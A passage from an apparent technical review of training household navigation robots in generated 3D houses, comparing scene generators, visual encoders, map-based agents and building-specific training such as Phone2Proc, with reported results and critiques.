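The same team also has some evidence that resemblance helps a network learn. They trained three copies of one network to find the lines where one object hides another, then tested them on artist-designed interiors. The copy trained on Infinigen Indoors had an average precision of 19.1, against 10.8 for one trained on natural landscapes from the team's earlier generator. The copy trained on Hypersim, a set of artist-designed interiors, reached 15.7, but Hypersim lacks exact labels for these lines, so the team had to estimate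 them. The large gap between the indoor- and outdoor-trained copies supports the realism view, but the test covers only vision and can't show whether believable furniture helps an agent search.

### Planning with a language model

Someone still has to write Infinigen's constraints for every kind of room. *Holodeck* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses the language model GPT-4 for that job. A user types a description, such as an apartment for a researcher with a cat, and GPT-4 proposes the room coordinates, materials, doors, windows, and a list of objects with their sizes. The program then matches each object to the closest of 51,464 3D models in a library, based on appearance, description and dimensions.

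When language models write coordinates directly, furniture often overlaps or ends up outside the room. Holodeck therefore has GPT-4 choose from ten kinds of spatial relation, including near, far, in front of, on top of, centre-aligned and facing. GPT-4 also picks an anchor, such as the bed in a bedroom, which a solver places first. The solver then tries positions for the nightstands and other pieces one at a time, and goes back a step when it can't place one.

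The solver never lets objects collide or lie outside the room, but it may break some of GPT-4's relations when it cannot satisfy them all. After 30 seconds, it returns the layout that satisfies the most of them.

In 120 paired comparisons of rooms, raters preferred Holodeck's to ProcTHOR's 64.4% of the time. Both systems could draw on the same object library. When raters judged only the coherence of the layout, they preferred Holodeck's rooms 56.9% of the time, so language-model planning brought a fairly small improvement in the quality that matters most for search.

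Later systems added a check of the finished room, which Holodeck lacks. *SceneWeaver* (2025) describes a language-model agent that chooses among scene-building tools, rates the result for realism, physical plausibility and fit to the request, and revises it. *SAGE* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two critics. One is a model that examines the room from above and from its four corners and suggests additions and moves. The other loads the room into Isaac Sim after every change and rejects placements that make objects collide or fall.

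### Borrowing arrangements from pictures

Image generators have learned from huge numbers of pictures how furniture usually stands together, but a picture doesn't give exact sizes or positions. SceneBloom therefore takes the arrangement from a picture and then repairs the geometry. The following bedroom example uses invented measurements to show how.

Given the request "a bedroom", the program finds three similar rooms in a reference collection and passes them to a vision-language model, which plans a 4.5 by 4 m room and divides the floor into functional zones. The sleeping zone is anchored by a bed against the north wall and also has two nightstands. The desk zone has a desk against the east wall and a chair. The remaining floor stays empty for walking. The model also writes a prompt of at most 25 words for each furnished zone.

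SceneBloom draws each zone with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. It adds a small adapter for each piece of furniture, trained on pictures of one particular 3D model in its library, so the bed in the picture is the same bed that will stand in the finished room. The diffusion model draws the whole group at once, so the nightstands are placed sensibly relative to the bed. A different random seed gives another arrangement of the same pieces.

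The next step converts the picture into a 3D layout. One network finds the objects, another estimates depth and the camera's properties, and a third gives each object a box with a size, position and direction. These estimates contain errors. In our bedroom, one nightstand overlaps the bed by 10 cm, and the chair is turned 40 degrees away from the desk.

Pushing the furniture apart would fix the overlap but leave the chair facing the wrong way. So before moving anything, SceneBloom uses the vision-language model to check the original picture again and list the relations it shows. Liu and colleagues call this list a contract. It can record that an object faces another, lines up with it, stands beside it, is near it, or has its back to the wall. Each relation has a confidence score, and SceneBloom ignores those below 0.75. For the bedroom, the contract records that the chair faces the desk (0.95),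 each nightstand stands beside the bed (0.9) and the bed has its back to the wall (0.95). A relation between the chair and the bed scores 0.5, so it has no effect.

The program first repairs the layout within each zone. It sets the bed against the north wall and slides the overlapping nightstand 10 cm outwards, keeping it beside the bed. It then treats the sleeping zone and the desk zone as separate rigid blocks. If the blocks obstruct each other, it moves them as whole units, and it enlarges the room only if they cannot fit.

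The program now checks the contract. The chair fails, so the program turns it back towards the desk after checking that it will stay inside the room and hit nothing. The vision-language model then generates candidate wall decorations and small objects, with positions given as fractions of the distance from a surface's centre to its edges. On a nightstand top of 50 by 40 cm, the position (0.4, −0.5) puts a lamp 10 cm from the centre along each axis. The program rejects the lamp if it would hang over the edge or touch another object.

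Liu and colleagues tested the contract on 50 rooms containing only furniture. The finished rooms broke 37.5% of the relations in the pictures without the contract and 4.3% with it. Neither version had any collisions, so the contract fixes errors that collision repair does not fix.

### How sound the rooms are

The same team compared SceneBloom with Holodeck, SceneWeaver and SAGE on ten each of bedrooms, living rooms, dining rooms, bathrooms and offices. They counted an object as colliding if its mesh intersected another object's mesh at all. To test stability, they ran each room in a physics simulator for two simulated seconds and counted an object as stable if it moved no more than 10 cm and turned no more than about 6 degrees.

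| Generator | Objects per room | Objects colliding | Rooms with a collision | Stable objects | Minutes per room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holodeck | 18.0 | 32.7% | 78% | 35.1% | 1.6 |
| SceneWeaver | 18.0 | 47.2% | 82% | 45.3% | 313.0 |
| SAGE | 34.2 | 12.7% | 78% | 45.1% | 73.6 |
| SceneBloom | 23.6 | 0% | 0% | 75.3% | 2.7 |

SceneBloom's lead is large, but the collision test is very strict. A vase that sinks a millimetre into a table counts the same as a bed that passes through a wardrobe. In their own tests, Li and colleagues counted only severe overlaps and found a 7% collision rate for Holodeck. The stability results also depend on the test. Xia and colleagues describe SAGE's rooms as almost perfectly stable in Isaac Sim, yet more than half of SAGE's objects failed the stability test here.

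Among furniture-sized objects, those at least 60 cm across, 31% moved too far in Holodeck's rooms and 26% in those of SAGE and SceneWeaver, compared with 3% in SceneBloom's. The objects that slip or topple in SceneBloom are therefore mostly small, and they matter less to an agent looking for a bed.

The comparison has two further weaknesses. Liu and colleagues ran Holodeck and SceneWeaver on the small open model that SceneBloom uses, although Holodeck was designed around GPT-4. Each generator also used its own furniture models, and SceneBloom's come from a small prepared library.

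GPT-4o, a language model, scored each room's visual quality from 0 to 10, using a view from above and a list of object positions and sizes. SceneBloom came first on all four criteria, ahead of SAGE by 6.18 to 5.91 on realism and by 4.76 to 4.54 on layout coherence. A score of 5 means that a room partly meets a professional designer's standard but has obvious flaws, so no generator did well on coherence. GPT-4o had instructions to ignore texture and lighting when judging realism, so the scores don't show whether the rooms would look like real homes to a robot's camera.

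### Cost and variety

Supporters of random variation have two replies. The first is that realistic scenes take longer to generate. SceneBloom takes 2.7 minutes per room, so a four-room house takes about 11 minutes, and 10,000 such houses would take one graphics card roughly 75 days. ProcTHOR is far faster, though a hundred cards running SceneBloom could finish in a day.

Realism also narrows variety. SceneBloom's library has 192 models, compared with ProcTHOR's 1,633, and every new piece of floor furniture needs its own trained adapter. A generator that aims for typical rooms will rarely produce an odd one, such as a living room with a bed. Some customers live in odd homes, and an agent that has only seen typical rooms may search them badly.

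Developers of recent scene generators argue that one system can provide both realism and diversity. Xia and colleagues treat the two as separate requirements. Their system, SAGE, varies each finished scene by moving the objects that matter for the task, generating new versions of them in other shapes and materials, or rebuilding the rest of the room. It generates its 3D models from text descriptions, so it is not limited to a fixed library.

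The best measurements of variety concern floor plans. Li and colleagues started with 1.08 million floor-plan images from a property website and kept about 314,000 that software could read reliably. They trained a language model to write new plans as a series of straight cuts, each dividing a space in two, which rules out overlapping rooms. They compared 500 of its plans with ProcTHOR's by counting the different patterns of connections between rooms. For a given number of rooms, the trained model produced 22.4 patterns on average and ProcTHOR produced 6.2.

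Its plans also connected every room more often, in 87.7% of cases against 72.6% for ProcTHOR. ProcTHOR checks that a robot can reach every room, so part of that gap may come from how Li and colleagues recorded openings without doors. Either way, learning from real homes made the floor plans more varied. The evidence that it made the furniture more varied is weaker, because the team's furniture figures measure how full the rooms are, not how much they differ.

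## The view that the policy should not see the difference

Random variation and realistic scenes both change the training houses. Another approach changes the policy's input instead. If a rendered sofa and a scanned one produce nearly the same input, a policy trained on rendered sofas should also work on scanned ones, without a better house generator.

The coverage bound from the randomisation view shows what this could gain. If the chance of failure depends only on $z=\varphi(s)$, the part of scene $s$ that reaches the policy, a new ratio replaces $C$:

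$$C_\varphi=\max_z\frac{Q(z)}{P(z)}\;\le\;\max_s\frac{Q(s)}{P(s)}=C$$

The new ratio is never larger, because merging scenes averages their ratios, and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. For example, wall colour has no effect on $C_\varphi$ if the input does not include it. But a filter that also removes information the policy needs will raise the failure rate everywhere.

### Encoders trained on real pictures

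The most common filter is a frozen visual encoder. CLIP learned to match 400 million images with their captions, so it had to produce similar features for sofas in very different photographs. DINOv2 learned from images without captions.

The ProcTHOR agent's frozen CLIP encoder comes from EmbCLIP, which Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Simple but Effective*. They trained two agents in RoboTHOR apartments, one with a frozen CLIP encoder and the other with a frozen network of the same size trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by category. The CLIP agent found its goal in 47% of test episodes and the ImageNet agent in 34%. Both encoders were trained on real pictures, so what an encoder learns from them also matters.

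Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, tested encoders by training each agent in a single ProcTHOR house, then changing the house's appearance but not its floor plan, object positions, goal or starting points. The full change replaced the wall, floor and ceiling materials, the lighting, the sky and many object models, and added clutter. The table covers four agents trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm, five times each in each of five houses.

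| Visual encoder | Success in the training house | Success after the full change |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the policy | 93% | 29% |
| MAE, frozen | 92% | 26% |
| I-JEPA, frozen | 90% | 39% |
| DINOv2, frozen | 92% | 66% |

MAE and I-JEPA are also pretrained image networks. MAE learns by filling in hidden patches of images, and I-JEPA by predicting the features of hidden regions. Freezing MAE prevented none of the loss, while DINOv2 prevented more than half. A more elaborate agent, which predicts the results of its actions and plans ahead, kept 80% with DINOv2 features and 54% with its own encoder.

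Changing only the wall, floor and ceiling materials still cut the simpler DINOv2 agent's success rate to 72%. The test is also narrow. Each agent trained in one house and could learn its layout, so the test measures whether the agent can cope with redecoration, which is easier than searching an unfamiliar house.

### What happens when the encoder is unfrozen

The main argument for freezing the encoder is that it would otherwise adapt to the simulator's images during training. *Embodied Visual Navigation with Automatic Curriculum Learning in Real Environments* (2020) gives this reason for freezing an encoder pretrained on real images, and *PoliFormer* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls freezing important for transfer to real robots.

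*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) explains how the damage occurs. In a toy version with invented numbers, an encoder has one weight for rendered images and another for real ones. Both weights equal 1, so the encoder outputs 1 for any sofa. The policy multiplies that output by its own weight, which starts at 0.2, and the correct result is 1.

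If the encoder is frozen, training on rendered sofas raises the policy's weight to 1, and the output is also correct for real sofas. If the encoder is trained too, small gradient steps raise the policy's weight to about 0.79 and the encoder's weight for rendered images to about 1.26, which multiply to 1. Training included no real images, so the encoder's weight for those stays at 1. The encoder therefore treats the two kinds of sofa differently, and the output for a real sofa is only about 0.79.

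The paper's remedy is to train the new layers on frozen features first and unfreeze the encoder afterwards. In the toy example, the policy's weight would already be 1 by then, so there would be no error left to distort the encoder.

Results from robots partly support this. *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation* (Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues, 2025) trained policies in HM3D scans to follow a route shown as a series of pictures, then tested each on 2,500 simulated routes and in 30 real runs. A policy with a frozen Theia encoder, a small network that imitates CLIP, DINOv2 and three other large models, succeeded on 91% of simulated routes and in 80% of real runs. An older design with an unfrozen ImageNet encoder succeeded on 87% of simulated routes but in only 40% of real runs.

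The worst result, though, came from a frozen ImageNet encoder. With it in place of Theia, the same policy design reached 79% in simulation but 13% in reality. Such differences between encoders do not always appear in simulation. *One Phase Is Enough* (2026) compared seven frozen encoders on a robot arm that pushes a peg into a hole. The best three were close in simulation, but on the real arm two of them succeeded only 1 and 3 times in 30 attempts, far behind the third, a successor to DINOv2.

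Freezing can also hurt performance, because an encoder trained on web photographs may leave out details that a robot needs, such as the exact position of a handle. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), freezing DINOv2 cut success on a set of simulated manipulation tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%, about the same as training an encoder from random weights. In *Offline Visual Representation Learning for Embodied Navigation* (2022), an agent had to reach the place shown in a photograph, and unfreezing its encoder raised success by 11.2 points when training also distorted the images at random.

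Both gains come from simulation, where an encoder can do better by fitting the simulator's images. But Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, found that gains from fine-tuning also carried over to real robots, across five encoders, five tasks and three robots. The risk in the toy example therefore doesn't always materialise.

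A compromise is to let the encoder change only a little. *DSPv2* (2025) tested this on a cart-pushing robot with LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to the encoder's frozen weights. In the original scene, LoRA and full fine-tuning both succeeded 90% of the time, and the frozen encoder 70%. In new settings, the success rate of full fine-tuning fell sharply, while LoRA's fell less than the frozen encoder's.

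None of these experiments compares frozen and unfrozen encoders in the move from generated houses to scans. A frozen encoder is not enough for that move, since the 2022 ProcTHOR agent kept CLIP frozen and found its goal in only 9.0% of HM3D episodes. This may be partly because the layers after CLIP, which compress its 100,352 numbers per image to 1,568, learned to do so entirely from ProcTHOR's images.

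### Teaching an encoder what to ignore

A web-trained encoder has to serve many purposes, so it records much that a robot doesn't need. *Robust Scene Transfer for PointGoal Navigation via Privileged-Sensor–Guided Contrastive Learning* (Zhalehmehrabi, Tezze and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder specifically to ignore what a place looks like. In PointGoal navigation, the robot receives the direction and distance to its goal and must reach it without hitting anything.

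The team drove a simulated robot along the same paths through environments with identical geometry but different appearance, which produced pairs of pictures taken from the same spot. They then used contrastive learning, which pulls the features of matching pictures together and pushes other pictures apart. For picture $i$ with match $j$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{i}=-\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}_{ij}/\tau_{ij})}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(\text{sim}_{ik}/\tau_{ik})}$$

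where $\text{sim}$ is the similarity of two feature lists, at most 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature that controls how strongly each pair counts.

The new element is a $\tau$ that depends on a laser scanner, which measures the distance to obstacles all around the simulated robot. For two pictures that don't match, $\tau$ ranges from 0.1 if the surrounding obstacles are completely different to 10 if they are identical. If two such pictures have a feature similarity of 0.5 and completely different surroundings, the pair adds $e^{5}$, about 148, to the denominator, and training pushes them strongly apart. If their surroundings are identical, the pair adds only $e^{0.05}$, about 1.05, and training hardly separates them. The features thus come to reflect where the obstacles are. The team froze the encoder after this stage, and the finished robot needs no scanner.

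They then trained a navigation policy in one room, a photo studio, and tested it in seven unseen environments with 100 episodes each. The new method's success rate averaged 68.7% in the four indoor test scenes, against 83.8% in the training room. With frozen DINOv2, success fell from 82.0% to 38.4%, and with frozen CLIP from 92.8% to 19.2%. Randomising the scenes during policy training lowered the new method's score from 63.6% to 54.3% over all the test scenes. The team attributes this drop to the random scenes having only plain floors, which taught the policy to expect them.

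Textured floors were also hard for the new encoder, which reached 49.4% on them, within the noise of the 45.7% from ordinary contrastive learning. On a physical robot, it succeeded in 60% of indoor runs and 40% of outdoor runs, but there were only ten runs in total.

It is also unclear whether the idea would work for finding objects. The robot knows where its goal is, so an encoder that records only obstacles is enough. An agent looking for a bed needs to tell it from a sofa of the same size, and the two look much alike in a laser scan.

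### A bottleneck of ten numbers

Eftekhar, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Visual Representations Improve Convergence and Generalization for Embodied AI*, kept the frozen CLIP encoder and added a filter that depends on the goal. The filter sits between the agent's vision and its memory, and works as follows:

1. CLIP turns the camera picture into its 100,352 numbers. Small trainable layers compress them, mix in codes for the goal word and the previous action, and produce a list $E$ of 1,568 numbers. The ordinary agent passes $E$ directly to its memory.
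2. A single trainable layer turns $E$ into 256 scores, and a softmax function converts the scores into positive weights $p_1,\dots,p_{256}$ that add up to 1.
3. The module stores 256 codes $c_1,\dots,c_{256}$. Each is a list of ten numbers, which start at random and change during training. The module mixes them according to the weights: $h=p_1c_1+p_2c_2+\dots+p_{256}c_{256}$.
4. Another layer expands the ten numbers in $h$ into a longer list, which goes to the memory and from there to the choice of action.

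Suppose there were only three codes of two numbers each, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Their mixture would be (0.6, 0.3). Everything the policy learns from the current image has to fit into a mixture like this, but with ten numbers instead of two. The same reward trains the codes and the rest of the policy, so the module has no separate objective for what to keep.

Such modules often collapse, meaning that training settles on a few codes and ignores the rest. Eftekhar and colleagues prevented this with dropout, setting a random 10% of the weights to zero at every training step before mixing. A policy that relied on one code would lose its information about the room whenever that code was dropped, so it does better to spread the information over many codes.

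They trained agents with and without the module for 435 million steps in ProcTHOR-10K and tested both zero-shot in three artist-designed sets.

| Test set | Success without codebook | Success with codebook | SPL without | SPL with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcTHOR, unseen houses | 67.7% | 73.7% | 0.490 | 0.484 |
| ArchitecTHOR | 55.8% | 58.3% | 0.383 | 0.356 |
| RoboTHOR | 51.3% | 55.0% | 0.242 | 0.237 |
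| AI2-iTHOR | 70.0% | 78.4% | 0.571 | 0.544 |

Success rose everywhere, but SPL fell slightly. The agent with the codebook took somewhat less direct routes but turned on the spot much less, and SPL doesn't count turns. In ArchitecTHOR, the codebook agent's episodes averaged 174 steps, compared with 222 for the ordinary agent. The codebook agent also scored about eight points higher there on a version of SPL that counts steps instead of metres.

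The 2.5-point gain in ArchitecTHOR is weak evidence because the team chose the best of five checkpoints of each agent by its score in these same validation houses. Scores also vary a lot with the choice of houses. The ordinary agent scored 55.8%, far above the 31.4% that Deitke and colleagues reported for a nearly identical agent, most likely because the lower score came from ArchitecTHOR's test houses. The 8.4-point gain in AI2-iTHOR is more convincing.

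When the team replaced CLIP with DINOv2, the codebook helped less, adding 2.3 points in AI2-iTHOR and 0.5 in RoboTHOR. Without a codebook, the switch to DINOv2 added 4.7 and 9.2 points, respectively. In RoboTHOR, the better encoder therefore helped more than the codebook.

To see what the bottleneck removes, Eftekhar and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal representations. With the codebook, the classifiers were worse at identifying which of 125 kinds of object were in view, but their accuracy at detecting whether the goal was visible within a metre rose from 87% to 92%.

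### Retraining only the eyes

The team's HM3D test bears directly on the idea of separating vision from decisions, though it was not zero-shot. They trained both agents for 200 million steps in ProcTHOR, then for another 200 million in scans. In one version, they retrained only what they call the adaptation module: the small layers after CLIP, the codes for the goal and previous action, and the layer that scores the codebook. They kept the memory and the layers that choose actions fixed.

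| Retrained on HM3D | Success without codebook | Success with codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation module only | 36.5% | 50.3% |
| Everything except CLIP | 58.0% | 55.0% |

The agent with the codebook found its goal in half of the HM3D episodes, even though its decision layers had never trained on a scan. This is good evidence that some of the searching behaviour learned in generated houses works in real ones, provided that the layers feeding it have learned to interpret scans. With full fine-tuning, the ordinary agent overtook the codebook agent. One plausible reason is that the ordinary agent could now adjust all its layers, while the ten-number bottleneck still limited what the codebook agent could use.

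An earlier study, *SplitNet* (2019), moved a PointGoal agent between simulators by updating only its visual encoder. Retraining the decision layers as well made the agent overfit to the new training scenes and fail in unseen ones. Eftekhar and colleagues saw no such failure, so the advantage of leaving the decision layers unchanged may depend on how much training data the new scenes provide.

### A map in place of a picture

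A modular agent can hide appearance more thoroughly by giving its search policy a map instead of images. *Object Goal Navigation using Goal-Oriented Semantic Exploration* (Chaplot, Gandhi et al., 2020) describes the best-known example, SemExp, which won the 2020 Habitat challenge.

SemExp uses a colour camera, a depth camera and a position sensor. At each step, Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on everyday photographs, marks the objects in the colour picture. The depth image gives the position of every pixel in space, so the program can attach the label "bed" to the points that belong to a bed. It then flattens the points onto a floor map of 5 cm squares. The map has 17 layers: one for obstacles, one for explored area and one for each of 15 kinds of object. A small network cleans up errors, and the program adds the result to the map so far.

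If the map already shows the goal object, the agent heads for it. If not, a trained policy uses the map to choose a location to explore, and chooses again every 25 steps. A conventional planner finds a path to that location and updates it at each step. The search policy is rewarded for getting closer to the goal object and does not learn to steer around obstacles such as chairs.

After 10 million training images, SemExp succeeded in 54.4% of episodes in unseen Gibson scans and 36.0% in MP3D. An agent that learned to turn images directly into movements reached 8.2% and 3.7% with the same amount of training, though such agents usually train for hundreds of millions of steps. A better comparison is a map-building agent that went to the edge of the explored area instead of learning where to search, which reached 40.3% in Gibson and 31.1% in MP3D. Most of SemExp's success therefore came from the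 detector, the map and the planner. Learning where to search added 14 percentage points in Gibson and 5 in MP3D.

Chaplot and colleagues trained in scans, so of the two experiments only SceneBloom's tested transfer from generated houses. Its agent, built in much the same way as theirs, reached 35.3% in HM3D. Neither agent's search policy receives wallpaper or lighting as input.

### Better detectors against better policies

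An agent built this way depends heavily on its detector. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* by changing one part of a modular agent at a time in five Gibson homes.

To isolate perception, they replaced the learned search with a simple rule that sends the agent towards a randomly chosen corner of its map. This agent succeeded in 77.7% of episodes with a standard Mask R-CNN and 83.8% with the same detector fine-tuned on Gibson images. Changes to a learned search policy mattered less: using another type of network changed success by 0.1 points, letting the policy choose any point on the map instead of a corner added 0.6, and a better reward added 1.4. Simple rules applied during the test, such as one that frees a stuck agent, added up to about 3 points.

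The team also inspected 1,000 episodes by hand and found 120 failures. The detector caused 68 of them, most often by mistaking a bed for a sofa. The agent got stuck in narrow spaces in 17 others, ran out of time in 15, and went to the wrong floor in 11.

These results support the claim that improving perception helps more than improving the policy, but only for detectors trained on indoor scans. The two detectors that clearly helped had both had such training, one on Gibson and the other on MP3D. Newer detectors without it did no better than the standard one, with success rates between 76.0% and 77.6%. In five HM3D buildings, the gap between the worst and best of five untuned detectors was 5 points. The 6-point gain on Gibson would not count as zero-shot, because fine-tuning a detector on images from the target set is a form of training on that set. Five people who tried the same task succeeded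 98% of the time, against 84.4% for the team's best-known configuration, so there is still plenty of room for improvement.

### General vision-language models

At the extreme, an agent can skip simulator training altogether. A vision-language model has already learned about homes from pictures and text, so it needs only instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash this way before trying to adapt it, and it scored 57.9% in HM3D and 41.0% in ProcTHOR. With 300 episodes per test, each score has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance cannot explain the gap.

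The model worked under quite different conditions from the ProcTHOR agent that scored 9.0%. At each decision, it received four pictures covering its whole surroundings, each with almost nine times as many pixels as the ProcTHOR agent's single view, and a list of its last 16 decisions. It chose a direction, and a program moved it up to 0.75 m that way, for up to 60 decisions per episode. Before it could stop, a second query with an extra, downward view had to confirm that the goal was within about a metre. Google has not published the model's training images, so they could include pictures of the test buildings. The 49-point difference therefore reflects much more than the model's familiarity with real pictures.

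Uni-NaVid, which learned navigation in HM3D scans, showed a gap of 17.6 points between 1,000 HM3D episodes and 655 ProcTHOR episodes, nearly the same as Gemini's. Generated houses are unfamiliar to an agent trained on real scenes, but the buildings differ in more than appearance, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is due to unfamiliar images.

### The layout is still different

The main objection to all these methods is that they hide differences in appearance but not in layout. An agent may recognise every sofa in a scanned home and still search it badly because its training houses were smaller or had only one floor. If the training houses had only one floor and the policy's input still shows a second, the ratio $C_\varphi$ stays infinite.

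The agents with the best exposure to real images fail in ways that fit this objection. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the shortest route an agent must cover before the goal first comes into view. In ProcTHOR, Gemini's success rate differed by 37.6 points between the third of episodes where this stretch was shortest and the third where it was longest. For Uni-NaVid, the difference was 37.3 points, and success varied almost as much with the number of rooms on the way. Both agents could evidently recognise many objects but had trouble finding those several rooms away.

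Map-building agents partly solve this problem, because a planner and the rule of exploring the nearest unknown area both work on any floor plan without training. This may be why such agents do reasonably well in scans. But their maps still rely on assumptions about layout. SemExp flattens everything onto one plane, so an upstairs bedroom can overlap the kitchen on the map. Wang and colleagues added a rule that restarts the map in such cases, and success in Gibson rose from 82.6% to 84.4%.

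Hiding more of the picture can also make the search harder, because an agent can use a room's appearance to infer what else is likely to be there. Tiles suggest a bathroom, and a nightstand suggests a bed. The codebook agent kept much less information about objects other than its goal, and a policy that sees only obstacles would have no basis for choosing one doorway over another.

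## The view that training scenes should be aimed

Random variation, believable houses and filtered images are all used to train a single policy that should work in any home. But a household robot may work in one home for years, and most of its training covers houses it will never enter. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReaDy-Go* that general navigation models often fail to use what is special about a site, and so succeed less often there than a policy trained for it.

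Some researchers therefore choose training scenes to suit one building, and others generate more of the situations in which a particular agent fails. The coverage bound from the randomisation view shows how each approach could help. It multiplies the failure rate in training by $C$, which is large when training rarely produces scenes that are common in the target. Suppose an ordinary generator would produce a customer's floor plan once in a million houses, so that the floor plan alone contributes a factor of a million to $C$. If every training house has that floor plan, the factor falls to 1, and only variation in furniture, light and so on still contributes to $C$.

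Aiming training scenes at an agent's weaknesses lowers its failure rate where that rate is highest. Suppose an agent fails in 60% of episodes with a hidden goal and 10% of the others, and half the episodes in the target homes have a hidden goal. Its overall failure rate is 35%. Halving its failures on hidden goals lowers that rate to 20%, while halving its failures on the others lowers it only to 32.5%.

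### From a phone scan to a thousand houses

*Phone2Proc*, by Deitke, Hendrix and colleagues (2022), several of whom had also worked on ProcTHOR, aims training scenes at a specific building. The user walks through the building with an iPhone or iPad for about ten minutes. An app based on Apple's RoomPlan software then produces a template with the walls, doors and windows, plus a 3D box around each large object, labeled as one of 16 types, such as sofa, bed or fridge. The template gives a sofa's size, position and direction, but not its shape or fabric, and it leaves out lighting and small objects.

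The ProcTHOR generator then builds 1,000 houses from this template. The walls, doors and windows stay where they are, so walls can meet at any angle, which they cannot in ordinary ProcTHOR houses. The generator replaces each large object with a random model of the same type in the same place. The volume shared by the model's bounding box and the scanned object's box must be at least 75% of the volume they cover together. If the scanned sofa is 2 m wide, a sofa of the same depth and height qualifies at 1.8 m wide (90%) but not at 1.4 m (70%).

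The method is domain randomisation, but the program keeps the floor plan and the large furniture fixed. It randomises nearly everything else, including materials, small objects, and the number, colour and strength of the lights. It also scatters boxes, dumbbells and plants on the floor so that the agent can't memorise one clear path. Generating the 1,000 houses takes about an hour on eight graphics cards.

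The agent has the same design as the 2022 ProcTHOR agent. It trains first in ProcTHOR-10K and then in the 1,000 houses, so each building gets its own copy of the policy. To prepare the agent for a physical robot, the team deducts 0.05 points when it bumps into things and varies the camera's horizontal field of view between 48 and 65 degrees. The comparison agent gets the same preparation but continues training for 5 million steps in ordinary ProcTHOR houses, so a difference between the two should come mainly from the houses.

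### Results in five real buildings

The team tested both agents on a LoCoBot robot in a three-room apartment, a six-room apartment, the physical RoboTHOR apartment, a conference room and a cafeteria. In each place, the robot looked for five objects from three starting points. Each run took 5 to 20 minutes, which limits how many a team can do. This comparison accounts for 150 of the study's 234 runs.

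The Phone2Proc agent succeeded in 70.7% of its runs (about 53 of 75) and the ProcTHOR agent in 34.7% (about 26 of 75). The standard error of this 36-point gap is about 8 points, so chance can't explain it. Deitke and colleagues report that Phone2Proc raised the odds of success by a factor of 1.39. That seems far too low, because odds of 53 to 22 are about 4.5 times odds of 26 to 49. Their figure comes from a coefficient of 0.33, which looks more like a difference between two success rates than a difference in log-odds.

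Phone2Proc helped most in the three homes, where the robot had to go from room to room, and less in the conference room and the cafeteria, which are single open spaces. When the goal was large, such as a bed, the robot seemed to get its bearings from familiar furniture and then head for the right room. If it got lost, it often went back to a familiar large object and started again. When the goal was an apple or a vase, which the scan does not record, it searched the whole place.

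Most failures were recognition errors. The agent repeatedly mistook a covered couch for a bed, and spare water-cooler jugs for vases. The training houses had only six vase models. Aiming the training scenes at a particular floor plan evidently did little to help the agent recognize objects.

A smaller comparison bears on the choice between variety and realism. The team trained an agent of the same design in 80 HM3D scans for 200 million steps and ran it in the physical RoboTHOR apartment. Only three of the five test objects are on HM3D's goal list, so each agent had nine runs.

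| Agent | Successes (of 9) | Success rate | Average episode length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in HM3D scans | 3 | 33.3% | 204.8 |
| Trained in ProcTHOR houses | 3 | 33.3% | 92.5 |
| Phone2Proc | 7 | 77.8% | 82.6 |

The results suggest that 80 real homes and 10,000 generated ones prepared the agent equally well, and that a scan of the test apartment prepared it better than either. But with nine runs each, a lead of four successes would arise by chance about 8% of the time between equally good agents. The apartment is also a poor test of realism, because it is a laboratory set made of movable wall panels. Its floor plan and walls may differ from those of the homes in HM3D as much as those of a generated house do.

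Phone2Proc is not strictly zero-shot. The agent never trains on pictures of the test building, and all its training objects come from ProcTHOR's library, but it does train in the building's own floor plan, with the bed and sofa in their real places. The agent's 70.7% therefore measures how well it finds things in a home it already partly knows. Only the ProcTHOR agent's 34.7% is a zero-shot score.

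### Variations or an exact copy

If the target building is known, an agent can be trained in an exact copy of it. Deitke and colleagues tested this in the RoboTHOR apartment, which has a hand-made digital replica that took five days to build. An agent fine-tuned only in the replica succeeded every time in simulation. In 15 real runs it succeeded 73.3% of the time, the same rate as the Phone2Proc agent.

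The two agents performed differently once the team changed the apartment. The replica agent failed when a goal object moved by 1.5 m, when clutter covered the floor, and when people walked around. After the team pushed the dining furniture closer to the wall, the replica agent stopped at a lamp while looking for the television. The lamp stood next to the television in the replica, so the agent had probably learned to look for the lamp. The Phone2Proc agent handled every change. Most of these tests used only the television as the goal, so they show that the problem occurs but not how often. The team also changed the camera's field of view and tested each agent with a full 15 runs. The replica agent's score dropped sharply, while the Phone2Proc agent's held up.

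*Automated Creation of Digital Cousins for Robust Policy Learning* (2024) reports a similar result for a robot that handles a real IKEA cabinet. One policy trained on an exact virtual copy of the cabinet and another on a range of similar cabinets. Both did well in simulation, but only the policy trained on similar cabinets worked on the real one. Simple domain randomisation did not close the gap between simulation and reality.

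Training in an exact copy of the target room can still help an agent that already has broad experience. *EmbodiedSplat* (2025) reconstructed rooms from iPhone captures and fine-tuned agents in each reconstruction for 20 million steps, without varying the room. The agents' task was to reach the place shown in a photograph. In ten real runs in a lounge, fine-tuning took an agent pretrained on HM3D from 5 successes to 7, and one pretrained on HSSD's designed houses from 1 to 4 or 5, depending on the reconstruction software. Ten runs are too few to distinguish 5 from 7, though the rise from 1 is more convincing.

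The same experiments suggest that more practice in apartments eventually stopped helping the agent in places unlike apartments. As pretraining on HM3D continued, scores in unseen HM3D buildings kept rising, but after about 400 million steps the agent no longer improved in the captured rooms, which included a classroom and the lounge.

### A scan that helps beyond the scanned rooms

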